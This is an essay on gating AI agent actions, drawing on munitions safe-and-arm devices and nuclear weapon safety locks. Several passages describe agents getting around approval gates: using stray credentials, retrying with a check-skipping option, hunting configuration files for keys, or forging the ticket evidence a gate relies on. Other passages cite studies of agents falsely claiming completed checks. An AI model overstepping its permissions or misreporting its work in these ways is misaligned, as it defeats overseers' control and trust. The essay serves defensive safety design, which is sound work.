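# Arming interlocks and staged commitment as a model for gating AI agent actions

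## What it means to gate an agent's action

A gate is any mechanism that prevents an action until stated conditions hold. Artillery shells, nuclear weapons, power grids and spacecraft all have gates, and laws that impose a waiting period before a contract binds work the same way. Many gates are interlocks, which are devices or rules that make one step physically or logically impossible until another condition holds. For example, an interlock stops a microwave oven from running while its door is open.

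Companies now let AI agents delete files, issue refunds, change who has access to a system and operate equipment. In April 2026, an agent deleted a database belonging to the company PocketOS. The makers of agents have added approval prompts, delays and two-step commands that resemble older arming interlocks, sometimes closely. But the older devices' track record may not predict how well these controls work, because an agent can plan, look for a way around them and write the request that its approver reads.

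Several of the older cases are weapons. The comparison with AI agents is limited to the logic of the weapons' safeguards: which conditions must hold, who or what checks them, and what happens when a check fails.

### Agents, tool calls and credentials

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling software tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. The term has no settled meaning. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, found vendors using it for everything from single-step question-and-answer programs to multi-step customer support, and proposed a scale based on what the model controls. At the bottom, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. Further up, a developer decides which functions exist, and the model picks which to run, when and with what inputs. At the top, the model writes and runs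 new code. A coding agent with command-line access sits near the top even if it has few other tools, because the command line can run almost anything.

A language model by itself only produces output such as text. To let it act, a developer supplies a list of tools and describes the inputs each one takes. The model can then reply with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and fills in the inputs. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives refunds for lost orders as an example of what a tool might do and describes the sequence. The application sends the model a request and the list of tools, the model returns a call, the application runs the code and sends back the result, and the model either answers or makes another call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same loop for Claude models. Code outside the model always runs the tool. This is usually the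 developer's code, but Anthropic's own code runs a few tools, such as web search.

A natural place for a gate is between the model's call and the code that runs it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three common arrangements. The harness, which is the software around the model, may stop before each consequential action and ask a person. It may let the agent act and show a person the results before work continues. Or it may let the agent run until a warning sign, such as sensitive data or an irreversible operation, triggers a halt. In each arrangement the permissions sit outside the model, which helps as long as the agent cannot edit the file that holds them.

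A command must also get past the access controls of its target system, which requires a credential, such as a key, token or password, that lets whoever holds it use the system. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for a common type called the bearer token, defines it as a token that anyone who possesses it can use. A database that receives a valid bearer token therefore cannot determine from the token whether an employee, a thief or an agent sent it.

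Credentials let a model's text change things in the world, and they are also the easiest way around a gate. *Back to the Future*, by two identity specialists at NIST, the US standards agency, warns that the keys to online services tend to grant broad access and are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Suppose the harness requires approval to use its "delete" tool, but a key that can delete data sits in a file on the same machine. An agent with a command line can read the file and send the deletion straight to the database service without triggering the approval prompt.

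*Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a design in which the model holds no credentials and can only propose actions. A separate program carries out a proposal only if it comes with a signed, expiring token tied to that exact action. A confused or hijacked model can still propose anything, but it cannot authorize its own proposals. The protection holds only while the agent has no access to a stray key.

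### From proposal to point of no return

For example, a small company might ask an agent to cut its cloud bill. The agent lists the company's databases, finds one called "customers-v1" that looks like a leftover copy, and sets out to delete it. Staged commitment splits the deletion into four steps, each with its own condition.

The agent first proposes an action by emitting a tool call that names the delete function and the database. Nothing has changed yet, so the request can be dropped without consequence. A well-designed system prevents changes to the request from this point on. In the design that *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes for business software, the harness saves the tool's name and inputs as a snapshot, sends the approver a request, and later runs that same snapshot, so the agent cannot alter the details after approval.

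Next the system arms, meaning it moves from a state in which the action cannot happen to one in which a single further step triggers it. The approver, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, accepts the request, and the system issues a one-time permission to delete "customers-v1". The data are still intact.

The system then holds the armed request for, say, 24 hours and notifies people who might object, any of whom can cancel it. The wait is useful only if new information can arrive during it. For example, an engineer may recognise the name, or a log may show that the company's website still reads from the database. An approval can also become stale when circumstances change, so the tokens in *Insuring Every Action* record the conditions at the time of the request and stop working if those conditions have changed too much.

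*Agent-First Tool API* departs from this order by putting the wait before arming. While the approver decides, the agent can do other work or plan alternative actions. This is convenient for an office assistant, but it weakens the gate if one of those alternatives reaches the same result without approval.

Finally, the system commits by taking the step after which nobody can reverse the action. This point of no return can come after the delete command runs. A soft delete, for example, hides data immediately but destroys it only after a set period, so that point comes when the period ends. If the company keeps a usable backup elsewhere, the point of no return comes later still, when the last backup is gone.

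Database engineers encountered the distinction between reversible and irreversible actions decades ago. Jim Gray, who helped develop the theory behind reliable databases, told the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's that the theory depends on actions being reversible. It treats "real" actions, such as drilling a hole in metal or firing a missile, separately because one can't undo them and can only make amends.

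Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a test for whether an agent's action can be exactly undone. Exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. A soft-deleted database can pass this test, but an email to a customer fails once it arrives, even if the sender deletes their copy. Their scheme has three classes between actions with no effect and irreversible ones: restorable, compensable at a bounded cost, and hard to recover.

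Their experiments also give reason to distrust an undo command. In one, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a separate paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other writer's work in all four versions of the test. Similarly, a company that restores last night's database this afternoon would lose this morning's orders.

A high-consequence action is one that, if wrong, would cause large harm that is hard or impossible to undo. Irreversibility alone does not justify a gate, because even a harmless action, such as sending a birthday greeting, can be irreversible. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) also sorts actions by reversibility and impact.

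Most agent actions fall well below that threshold and need no gate. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A Claude model classified each call separately, so the figure would miss harm that builds up over a series of calls that each look harmless. The sample also ends in early 2026, when software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. Even if the true share were several times higher, most actions would still need no gate, but 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions.

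### Letting a wrong action through, or blocking a right one

A gate can fail by letting a wrong action through or by blocking a right one. In the example, the company loses its customer records if the gate lets the wrong action through. Blocking a right action usually just delays the work, but if an agent is trying to cancel a stolen password, the delay gives the thief more time to use it.

Reducing one type of error usually increases the other, because the approver works from incomplete evidence. For example, an approver might give each request a suspicion score and block everything above a threshold. Legitimate and mistaken deletions will both get middling scores, since the commands may be identical. Lowering the threshold to stop more mistaken deletions therefore blocks more legitimate ones too, and raising it lets more of both through.

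Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a mode in which an AI model replaces the human who approves actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The model checks actions in two stages. A quick first check, told to block when in doubt, wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real cases of overreach (an agent's action beyond what its user authorised). A slower second check then reviewed the actions the first had flagged. Wrongful blocks fell to 0.4%, from about 850 actions to 40, but misses rose to 17%, or roughly nine of the 52. The 17% is a rough figure because there were so few cases, but the second check could not have reduced misses, since it can only overturn blocks and cannot catch what the first check let through.

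Better evidence can ease the trade-off. Waghmare and Sufi worked out where different gates would have paused to ask for approval in 2,158 recorded agent runs. The table compares three of these gates on the harmless runs and on the 29 attacks that the researchers could tie to a particular action.

| Gate tested by Waghmare and Sufi | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions held, out of 29 |
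| --- | --- | --- |
| Holds only high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 |
| Holds actions that write rather than read | 1,895 | 18 |
| Also tracks what the agent has read during the session | 1,904 | 29 |

The second gate holds twice as many attacks as the first but adds some 800 requests. The third holds 11 more attacks than the second and adds only nine requests because, unlike the other two, it takes into account that an agent that has already read private data could leak it through an ordinary-looking web request. All 11 of those holds depend on treating web requests as possible leaks, and every run came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. I would not expect the same margin elsewhere, but the mechanism is general.

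A human approver complicates the trade-off further because every needless prompt uses up some attention. NIST warns that people who face too many prompts learn to click "allow" by reflex. At that point, making the gate stricter leads to more misses. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, which could reflect inattention, or most of the requests could have been fine.

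### Where wrong actions come from

How well a gate works also depends on what causes the wrong action. The simplest cause is a fault or accident, such as a dropped shell, a shorted wire, or a program stuck in a loop. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) lists endless retry loops among the ways agents cause harm that their operators never intended. Because a fault does not search for a way around the gate, it will rarely satisfy two unrelated conditions that must both hold before anything happens.

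Checking credentials does nothing to stop an honest mistake, because the request is properly formed and authorized. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it might have been someone else's. A delay might prevent this kind of mistake, as might a review by someone who knows whose job it is.

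Outside attackers act deliberately, so unlike faults, they can study a gate and target its weakest part. They may steal a credential or plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection. If the agent follows those instructions, it uses its owner's credentials to do the attacker's work.

The remaining source is the agent itself, pursuing its task by a route nobody authorised. One agent in the same log hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. Another ran a software release that failed a preliminary check, then retried with an option that skips the check. Both agents were still working on their assigned tasks, and nobody had hijacked them. Anthropic has enough examples of such overreach to tune its classifier against it. The company lists a model with its own goals as a separate threat, which it was not seeing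 in practice in March 2026. An overreaching agent and a model with its own goals look much alike to a gate, because both send requests from inside with valid credentials.

These sources can be hard to tell apart. An agent told to "clean up old branches" issued a command to delete copies of code on a shared server, when the user may have meant only those on the local machine. Whether that is a mistake or an overreach depends on how one reads the instruction.

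Each of the older safeguards addresses only some of these sources of wrong action. Arming devices in munitions mainly address accidents. Coded locks on nuclear weapons keep out people who lack the code, the two-person rule restrains an insider acting alone, and waiting periods give errors and hasty decisions time to surface. An agent can cause a wrong action in any of the four ways. When it overreaches, it most resembles the insider, except that it can try another route within seconds of a refusal. For each safeguard, we therefore need to know which of the four sources it stops and whether it still stops them when an agent makes the request.

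## Safe-and-arm devices in munitions

A safe-and-arm device keeps a munition inert until someone has launched it and it has travelled a safe distance. A missile may spend twenty years in depots, on trucks and in ships' magazines, where crews can drop it, overheat it or connect it to faulty test equipment. The device must keep the warhead safe throughout, then let it arm seconds after a real launch.

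In *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles*, Fowler (1999) recorded what engineers at the US Navy's China Lake laboratory had learned about these devices over more than thirty years. He wrote it partly because budget cuts had given new engineers fewer chances to learn by building one. He counts accidental arming as a safety failure even when nothing explodes. An operator who applied the same rule to an AI agent would record every deletion that came within one step of running without its conditions being met, including those that someone happened to cancel in time.

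### What the standard requires

The US military standard MIL-STD-1316 sets the rules for fuzes, the components that set a munition off, and the safe-and-arm devices within them. DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a US Army briefing, traces the standard's central rule, a requirement for two independent conditions, to fuzes designed during the Second World War. Earlier fuzes mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off unintentionally. Revision F of the standard replaced *MIL-STD-1316E* in 2017, and the US Military's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023) keeps it in force. The numerical limits below come from revision E, but the 2024 Army briefing gives the same numbers.

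Under the requirements Fowler describes, a device needs at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent arming on its own. Different physical conditions must release them, and at least one must arise after the munition has started to move. A launch command can count as a condition only if it irreversibly commits the munition to launch. An arming delay then keeps the device safe until the munition is far enough away that a blast would not endanger the people who fired it. Designers sometimes shorten the delay when the target may shoot back.

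No single fault may arm the device before launch. In principle, a designer could keep a part whose failure would arm it if the chance of that failure were below one in a million. Fowler advises designing such parts out, because almost nobody can demonstrate a rate that low.

*MIL-STD-1316E* allows at most one safety failure in a million fuzes before someone deliberately starts the arming sequence. Once a launch is under way, it allows premature arming in at most one fuze in 10,000 before the shell leaves its tube, and one in 1,000 between the tube and the safe distance. The limit on a shell going off inside the tube stays at one in a million.

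The device must also work when it should, up to 99.5% of the time, and adding safety features makes this harder. With two independent features, a wrongful release requires both to fail, so those probabilities multiply, but either feature can wrongly refuse a launch, so those probabilities roughly add. If each wrongly refuses one launch in 200, the pair refuses about one in 100. Fuze designers openly favor safety in this trade-off, normally accepting safety failures only at rates a hundred to a thousand times lower than the rates they accept for duds.

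Software has made the rules stricter. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) presents a draft of revision F that requires the logic controlling arming to do nothing else and to run apart from the munition's other systems. Any software that cannot be separated this way counts as part of the safety system and must meet the same standard. By that rule, if an approval check shared a machine and files with a coding agent, the agent would be part of the safety system.

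### Choosing evidence of a launch

Two locks achieve little if ordinary handling can open them both, so Fowler sets out rules for the evidence that should open each. The best evidence is a physical condition that occurs only during launch. The device should sense it directly, because any part in between can distort a signal or produce a false one. The condition should be strong, last until the munition is a safe distance away, and arrive in a set order within a short time window. It should also originate outside the weapon. An internal battery, for example, can start by accident, so battery power is poor evidence of a launch.

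Launch acceleration satisfies nearly all of these rules. Dropping a missile jolts it sharply, but nothing in storage or transport pushes it as hard for as long as its motor does. The Navy's Mark series of devices relied on that difference. Between 1957 and Fowler's report in 1999, the Navy put over 175,000 of them into service without a safety failure.

That record can't establish a rate of one in a million, because a device that failed once in 58,000 would still have about a 5% chance of producing 175,000 clean results. Fowler acknowledges that nobody can afford to test finished devices down to the required rate. His laboratory relied on sound design and close inspection during manufacture. Even the formal tests could miss defects. In one case a technician ruined a batch of latches during heat treatment and told no one. The latches broke in drop and safety tests, although the unit had passed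 every test required by the military's standard.

Fowler's example of badly chosen evidence is a device that waits for two signals, one showing that the crew intends to launch and the other that the missile has made its first manoeuvre. The signals for these seemingly separate events each reach the device as a steady voltage on a wire, so one stray voltage in the wiring can imitate both and arm the device without a launch.

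Good evidence isn't always available. A bomb dropped from an aircraft experiences little that is unique to its release, so bomb fuzes tend to be much more complex than missile fuzes, according to Fowler.

### Two safeguards that fail together

Two safety features are required because both are much less likely to fail together than either is to fail alone. If each fails once in 1,000 opportunities and the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million. Using two also makes the claim testable, because each feature can be tested separately. Showing a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, whereas showing one in a million directly takes about three million.

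Fowler warns that the multiplication is valid only if the features are independent, and that complete independence is impossible. For example, two mechanical locks in the same housing both depend on that housing. When one cause defeats both safeguards, he calls it a common-mode failure, which engineers also call a common-cause failure.

A handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a simple way to include shared causes, known as the beta factor model. Let Q be the rate at which one safeguard fails and β the share of those failures whose cause also takes out the other safeguard. The rate at which both fail is then approximately

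((1 − β) × Q)² + β × Q

With Q at one in 1,000 and β at a tenth, the first term is 0.00000081 and the second is 0.0001. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the one-in-a-million figure for independent safeguards, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. A third safeguard exposed to the same cause would shrink only the first term and leave the total almost unchanged. Shared causes would no more than double the independent figure only if they accounted for at most about one in 1,000 of each safeguard's failures.

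Measured shares for industrial hardware are usually below a tenth but well above one in 1,000. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that among paired motor-driven pumps in US nuclear plants, about 1% of failures to start disabled both pumps. The share was about 3.5% among failures caused by the surroundings, such as heat or debris. The overall 1% share would put the joint rate in the example near one in 86,000.

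Buying different equipment reduces shared-cause failures less than one might expect. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing that seals the shaft failed on two pumps, one driven by an electric motor and the other by a turbine. The NRC handbook also instructs analysts not to rule out a shared cause because the second component passed a test after the first one failed. Most shared weaknesses are rare enough that the second component would pass anyway.

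### Why an agent cannot vouch for itself

According to DEVCOM Armaments Center, Army analysts can assume in these calculations that a software-controlled trigger fails 100% of the time, then check whether the remaining safeguards still meet the limit. The same assumption is useful for an AI agent. If designers assume the agent is certain to request the wrong deletion and describe it as safe, any protection has to come from safeguards outside the agent.

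Fowler considers a close parallel, in which a missile's guidance computer signals to the safe-and-arm device that a launch has occurred. The device cannot distinguish a real launch from a computer malfunction that produces the same signal, so the computer itself would have to meet the one-in-a-million limit. Fowler considers this too expensive in most cases and advises against the design. In *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, a training exercise from the Army's fuze office, Lalbahadur (2018) presents a similar proposal as invalid and asks why. One of the answer choices is that the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly.

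An agent that writes "I have checked that a backup exists" is in the same position as the guidance computer, and agents' reports are wrong far more often than one time in a million. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Fewer would mislead a gate, because some of the errors are minor, such as a miscounted list. But one agent in the paper's wider collection pushed a fix and reported that the live system was "deployed and healthy" before the new version had started. The health check was real, but it had tested the previous version.

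Reports about whether the agent did a check at all may be worse. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review, all small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to read even one distinctive line from at least one file. In 80.4% of those cases, or about 55% of all runs, its report claimed a complete review or failed to disclose the gap. The most thorough model, Claude Fable 5, covered every file in 47 of 100 runs. If these rates carried over to our example, a gate that opened whenever the agent said it had checked every file that uses "customers-v1" would often open on a false statement.

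Honest reports also leave a lot out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' accounts of their work mentioned about one action in eleven.

As in munitions, arming evidence must come from outside the agent. Before the agent can delete the database "customers-v1", the storage system might have to confirm to the gate that it holds a restorable backup, and a person might have to open a ticket that names the database. The table applies four of Fowler's rules to this deletion.

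| Fowler's rule for evidence | Counterpart for deleting "customers-v1" | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occurs only at launch | The ticket names this database and this deletion | A general ticket to "clean up storage" fits many deletions |
| The device senses it directly | The gate queries the storage system | The gate reads the agent's summary of the query |
| Originates outside the weapon | A person opens the ticket from an account the agent cannot use | The agent has a key to the ticket system |
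| Arrives in order and on time | The ticket precedes the request, and the backup is newer than the last change to the data | The backup is from last night and lacks this morning's orders |

### Building the rule into software

The gate can query each outside system itself, or the agent can deliver evidence it cannot forge. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes the second arrangement. The agent declares the action it wants to take and receives a random identifier for that request. It then contacts several outside services, each of which checks one fact and signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time. A central program verifies the signatures, applies a fixed rule to the facts and refuses by default. To release new software, for example, the agent would need signed answers from the testing system, the code-review system and the security scanner,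 and it could not reuse them for a different release.

Fowler describes the same remedy for missiles. If the guidance computer must carry the message, engineers can have the message include coded information from the sensor, which the safe-and-arm device checks. He adds that the code must be secure enough that a malfunctioning computer cannot produce it by itself.

Software engineers apply a version of the rule to their own build systems. SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built, requires the build platform's control system to write the record, because the customer whose code runs on the platform could falsify it. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) likewise propose placing the decision to accept an agent's work on the delivery platform, where the agent cannot influence it. They point out that many current controls on coding agents, such as rule files and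 checks on tool calls, run inside the agent's own harness.

Such a system also needs a rule for missing or outdated evidence. In *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026), the gate refers the decision to a person when the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, and blocks the action when a required record of where the evidence came from is missing. This is fail-safe, because the data stays in place if the connection to the backup system breaks. *RegenHarness* (2026), a control system for robots, never treats a component's own "done" signal as sufficient proof of completion. It also rejects evidence gathered under an earlier version of the task's state, which would have caught the "deployed and healthy" report.

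### Where the comparison breaks down

Imitating launch acceleration requires pushing a missile very hard for several seconds, but most digital evidence is a record, such as a ticket, that anyone with write access can create. If the agent finds an administrator's key that works on both the ticket system and the backup system, it can open the ticket and mark the backup as complete. Two conditions that looked independent then fail for a single reason, as happened with the stray voltage in Fowler's example.

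Signatures help only while the keys and the systems behind them are secure. Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid signature shows who produced a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may still be false or leave out something important. *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) allows for an agent that supplies wrong evidence, but its gate works only if the agent cannot change the signing keys, the policy, the program that evaluates the evidence or the gateway that carries out the action. The operator must also trust the systems that establish identity and report the state of the world. For a company whose agents run with an engineer's full access, meeting those conditions could take more work than building the gate.

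An agent can safely produce some of the evidence its gate requires, but not all of it. Before a deletion, the agent may create the backup itself if the storage system verifies it, because the backup only has to make the data recoverable. The agent may not open the ticket itself, because the ticket is supposed to show that a person wants the deletion. A munition's flight provides both kinds of assurance, since the acceleration indicates that someone launched it and the distance protects the crew if it goes off early. An agent's gate usually needs one source to show that a person wants the action and another to show that a mistake can be recovered from.

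A gate is also more likely to fail when the requester can search for a way around it. Suppose a company's systems offer 100 separate routes to a deletion, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unguarded. A random fault that hits one route has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, while an agent that tries all 100 has almost a 1 in 10 chance of finding an opening. Failure rates measured under ordinary use are therefore a poor guide to how well a gate will hold up against an agent that keeps looking after a refusal.

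A safe-and-arm device also can't distinguish a wise launch from a mistaken one, because a missile accelerates just as hard toward the wrong target. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts the same limit for signed evidence. An agent can satisfy every condition for an action that its user never wanted, or break a harmful goal into steps that each pass the checks. A backup would make the mistaken deletion recoverable, but it wouldn't reverse a payment to the wrong supplier.

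The uniqueness rule is the hardest to transfer. Some agent actions do follow a distinctive outside event. A refund can wait for the carrier's scan of the returned parcel, and a payment can wait for the warehouse to record a delivery. But deleting an old database, cancelling a job or changing someone's access rights may follow nothing except an instruction, and the surrounding records look the same whether the instruction was right or wrong. These actions are closer to the bomb than to the missile. A designer can create the missing event by requiring a person to open a ticket, much as nuclear weapon engineers created signals that stray electricity is very unlikely to reproduce. But each such event takes some of a person's attention, and if the agent writes the text the person reads before opening the ticket, the agent is again supplying part of its own evidence.

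## Nuclear weapon safety switches and permissive action links

Nuclear weapons have safeguards against accidents and unauthorized use. Safety switches and the parts around them stop a weapon from detonating in an accident, such as a plane crash or a fire. They rely on a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce, and the signal does not need to be secret. A permissive action link is a lock that leaves the weapon unusable until someone enters a code. It protects against an ally, thief or rogue officer who already has the weapon, so someone else must keep the code secret.

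Both kinds must also let the weapon work. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, requires that a weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and never detonate otherwise. The always and never requirements conflict, because a lock that stops a thief can also stop an authorized crew whose code is late or lost.

### The Goldsboro crash

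On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two four-megaton hydrogen bombs broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. The bomber was on airborne alert, a Cold War practice of keeping loaded bombers in the air so that they could strike at short notice.

Both bombs were set to "safe". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) recounts the accident from a report by Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The aircraft's break-up pulled out safety pins that normally come out only when a person starts the arming process. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through the rest of its normal arming sequence as it fell. It did not detonate because one switch was still on "safe". The other bomb fell without a parachute, so a later stage of its sequence never began, but the impact turned its switch to "armed" and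 damaged the contacts inside.

Three years before the Goldsboro accident, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate before a weapon could detonate. At Goldsboro, a single cause defeated all but one of the safeguards on one bomb and, on the other bomb, moved the switch that had held on the first. Both failures were very unlikely to happen to the same bomb, because the parachute that let the arming sequence continue also softened the landing, but this protection was more luck than design.

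Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the 1961 Goldsboro crash in 1969. Restricted Data's *The Final Switch* (2013), a post on a historian's blog, explains that he was checking a popular account of the accident. He corrected several errors, including an overstated yield, but agreed that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013) reports his conclusion that this model of bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert. The National Security Archive notes that the switch worked as its designers intended at Goldsboro but had failed in other incidents, so its success there is poor evidence that it would work in another crash.

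*A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes Sandia's lesson that a bomb falling out of a disintegrating aircraft experiences much the same conditions as one that a crew drops on purpose, so the fall cannot show that anyone wanted the bomb to go off. Likewise, an AI agent's command to delete the database "customers-v1" is identical whether or not the user wants it gone.

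### Barriers, signals and parts that fail first

A second accident showed that designers had also misjudged fire. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and burned, along with parts of the weapons. Designers had assumed that an accident would disable a weapon, because heat would open soldered joints and a short circuit would produce a dud. But when Sandia tested wiring, circuit boards and switches under such conditions, the parts behaved unpredictably and could pass electricity toward the firing circuits. Donnell's rule is to assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity can all occur in one accident, in the worst possible order.

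One of Sandia's three safety principles is isolation, which means surrounding the parts essential to detonation with a barrier that keeps out any energy capable of setting them off. The barrier needs an opening so that the weapon can still be used, and a switch called a strong link controls that opening. The strong link blocks energy until it receives the right signal, and it is built to survive severe accidents.

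Incompatibility means that the right signal must be unlike anything an accident could produce. The unique signal is a pattern of pulses that engineers choose for this purpose and treat as evidence of human intent. If stray electricity produced long and short pulses at random with equal odds, it would match a given pattern of 20 pulses about once in a million tries. Real accidents don't follow those odds, so engineers also compare each pattern with natural signals such as lightning and static.

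According to the Department of Defense, modern weapons need two such signals, one showing that a person intends to use the weapon and another showing that it is following the expected flight path. Designers must not store the intent signal in the weapon, and a person must enter it. A wrong pattern locks the strong link in its safe state.

Inoperability is needed because no barrier survives everything. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a lower level of heat or damage than the strong link. A fire therefore disables the weapon before it destroys the barrier. Designers base weak links on physical properties such as melting points, which stay the same in every accident, and try to place them beside the strong links so that both are exposed to the same fire. The weapon's safety then depends on which part fails first, which engineers can predict without foreseeing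 the particular accident.

The requirements limit the probability of a premature detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million in a credible accident. Both limits apply only until someone sends the signals that enable the weapon. They also apply to each weapon separately, so a stockpile of 10,000 could just meet the limit for normal conditions and still carry an overall risk of about one in 100,000. An operator with thousands of AI agents would likewise need to multiply the risk per agent by the number of agents.

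As with the Navy's safe-and-arm devices, a clean record cannot confirm rates this low. Donnell counts 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. If each accident had carried a one in eleven chance of detonation, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none. He argues that no number of destructive tests could confirm such rates either, because the range of possible accidents is too uncertain.

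The clean record also delayed repairs. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts could not say how likely some older weapons were to detonate in certain accidents. Senior officials decided that further study and gradual improvement were acceptable because no accidental detonation had occurred. The National Security Archive (2022) describes the dispute using a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official. In 1974, a Sandia vice president wrote that the government needed to retire or modify seven air-delivered weapons. Sandia staff then showed officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts, and some officials took this as an attack on their management. The Pentagon did not ban one missile with safety problems from bombers on peacetime alert until 1990, after senators and the *Washington Post* had taken up the issue.

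### A lock whose code is somewhere else

A unique signal does little to stop a person who has the weapon and its manual. The risk of such misuse grew as the United States stationed nuclear weapons with NATO allies in Europe, including some weapons intended for use by allied forces. President Kennedy wondered whether American control over these weapons "actually conformed to law", according to a National Security Archive page, and officials feared that an ally might seize one or that a disturbed individual might try to fire one. Kennedy halted further deliveries until plans for locks were under way.

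*National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (White House, 1962), President Kennedy's order of June 6, committed the government to buying permissive links for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options. The narrowest covered missiles in Turkey and Italy and some allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the widest, which Wiesner expected to cost about $23 million and to take until August 1964.

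Wiesner's memo lists four aims a lock might serve, in order of technical difficulty. The table shows his judgement of each aim next to the nearest equivalent for an AI agent.

| Aim of the lock in 1962 | Wiesner's judgement | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop a disturbed individual | Partly achieved already; locks would "probably" be decisive | One faulty or hijacked agent |
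| Meet legal and political requirements for US control | Outside his review | A company must show that it controls what a supplier's agent does |
| Stop unauthorized use by US or allied forces in a crisis | Locks would deter it | Agents and staff trying to end an outage quickly |
| Stop an organized group or foreign power that seizes a weapon | Not fully achievable without more development | An attacker or agent that controls the machine holding the data |

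The memo left open who would hold the codes. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold them and that, if circumstances demanded it, they could go to the American officer guarding the weapons. That officer could then unlock the weapons, and Wiesner acknowledged that this arrangement would restore the readiness and control that already existed.

Elliott (2005) explains in *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* that every choice of who holds the codes carries a risk. If one headquarters keeps them all, an enemy could make the whole stockpile useless by destroying that headquarters or cutting its communications. The farther down the chain of command the codes go, the more likely someone is to obtain and misuse them.

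Many commanders cared more about weapons always working when ordered than about preventing accidental or unauthorized detonation. In 1959, General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, called for a balance between safety and "weapon reliability and quick reaction time". Sandia's engineers offered devices they nicknamed "goofproofers", which would let a weapon finish arming only under the right flight conditions. Air Force officers replied that they had no personnel who goofed off. The Navy long kept a removable part out of its shipboard weapons until a local commander released it, but considered that procedure intolerable for submarine missiles because it would slow a launch.

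The locks for NATO weapons went ahead, and in March 1963 a National Security Council memo, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), gave the programme top priority within the government. Officials had not yet decided whether to fit locks to the Minuteman, a missile that crews launch from underground control centres in the United States. In August 1963 they were still waiting for a feasibility report before making that decision, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

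### The dispute over eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later worked at Princeton, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros. He told HuffPost that "everyone knew the combination." He said the command's officers had resisted the locks and feared that a real code would delay a launch.

Members of Congress asked the Pentagon about the claim. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the military's answer that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM". According to Commonplace Facts (2020), a history blog, the military added that enabling a missile and launching it are separate processes and that the control centres did not store the codes.

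Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. According to a 1973 technical manual, the code switches on the relevant panel are normally set to eight zeros, and the launch checklist from that period has no step for entering anything else. He quotes Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes "removing the launch enable code" from the control centres and installing panels that needed a code from higher authority. The Air Force sent Congress a picture of the newer panel and did not mention the change in its answer.

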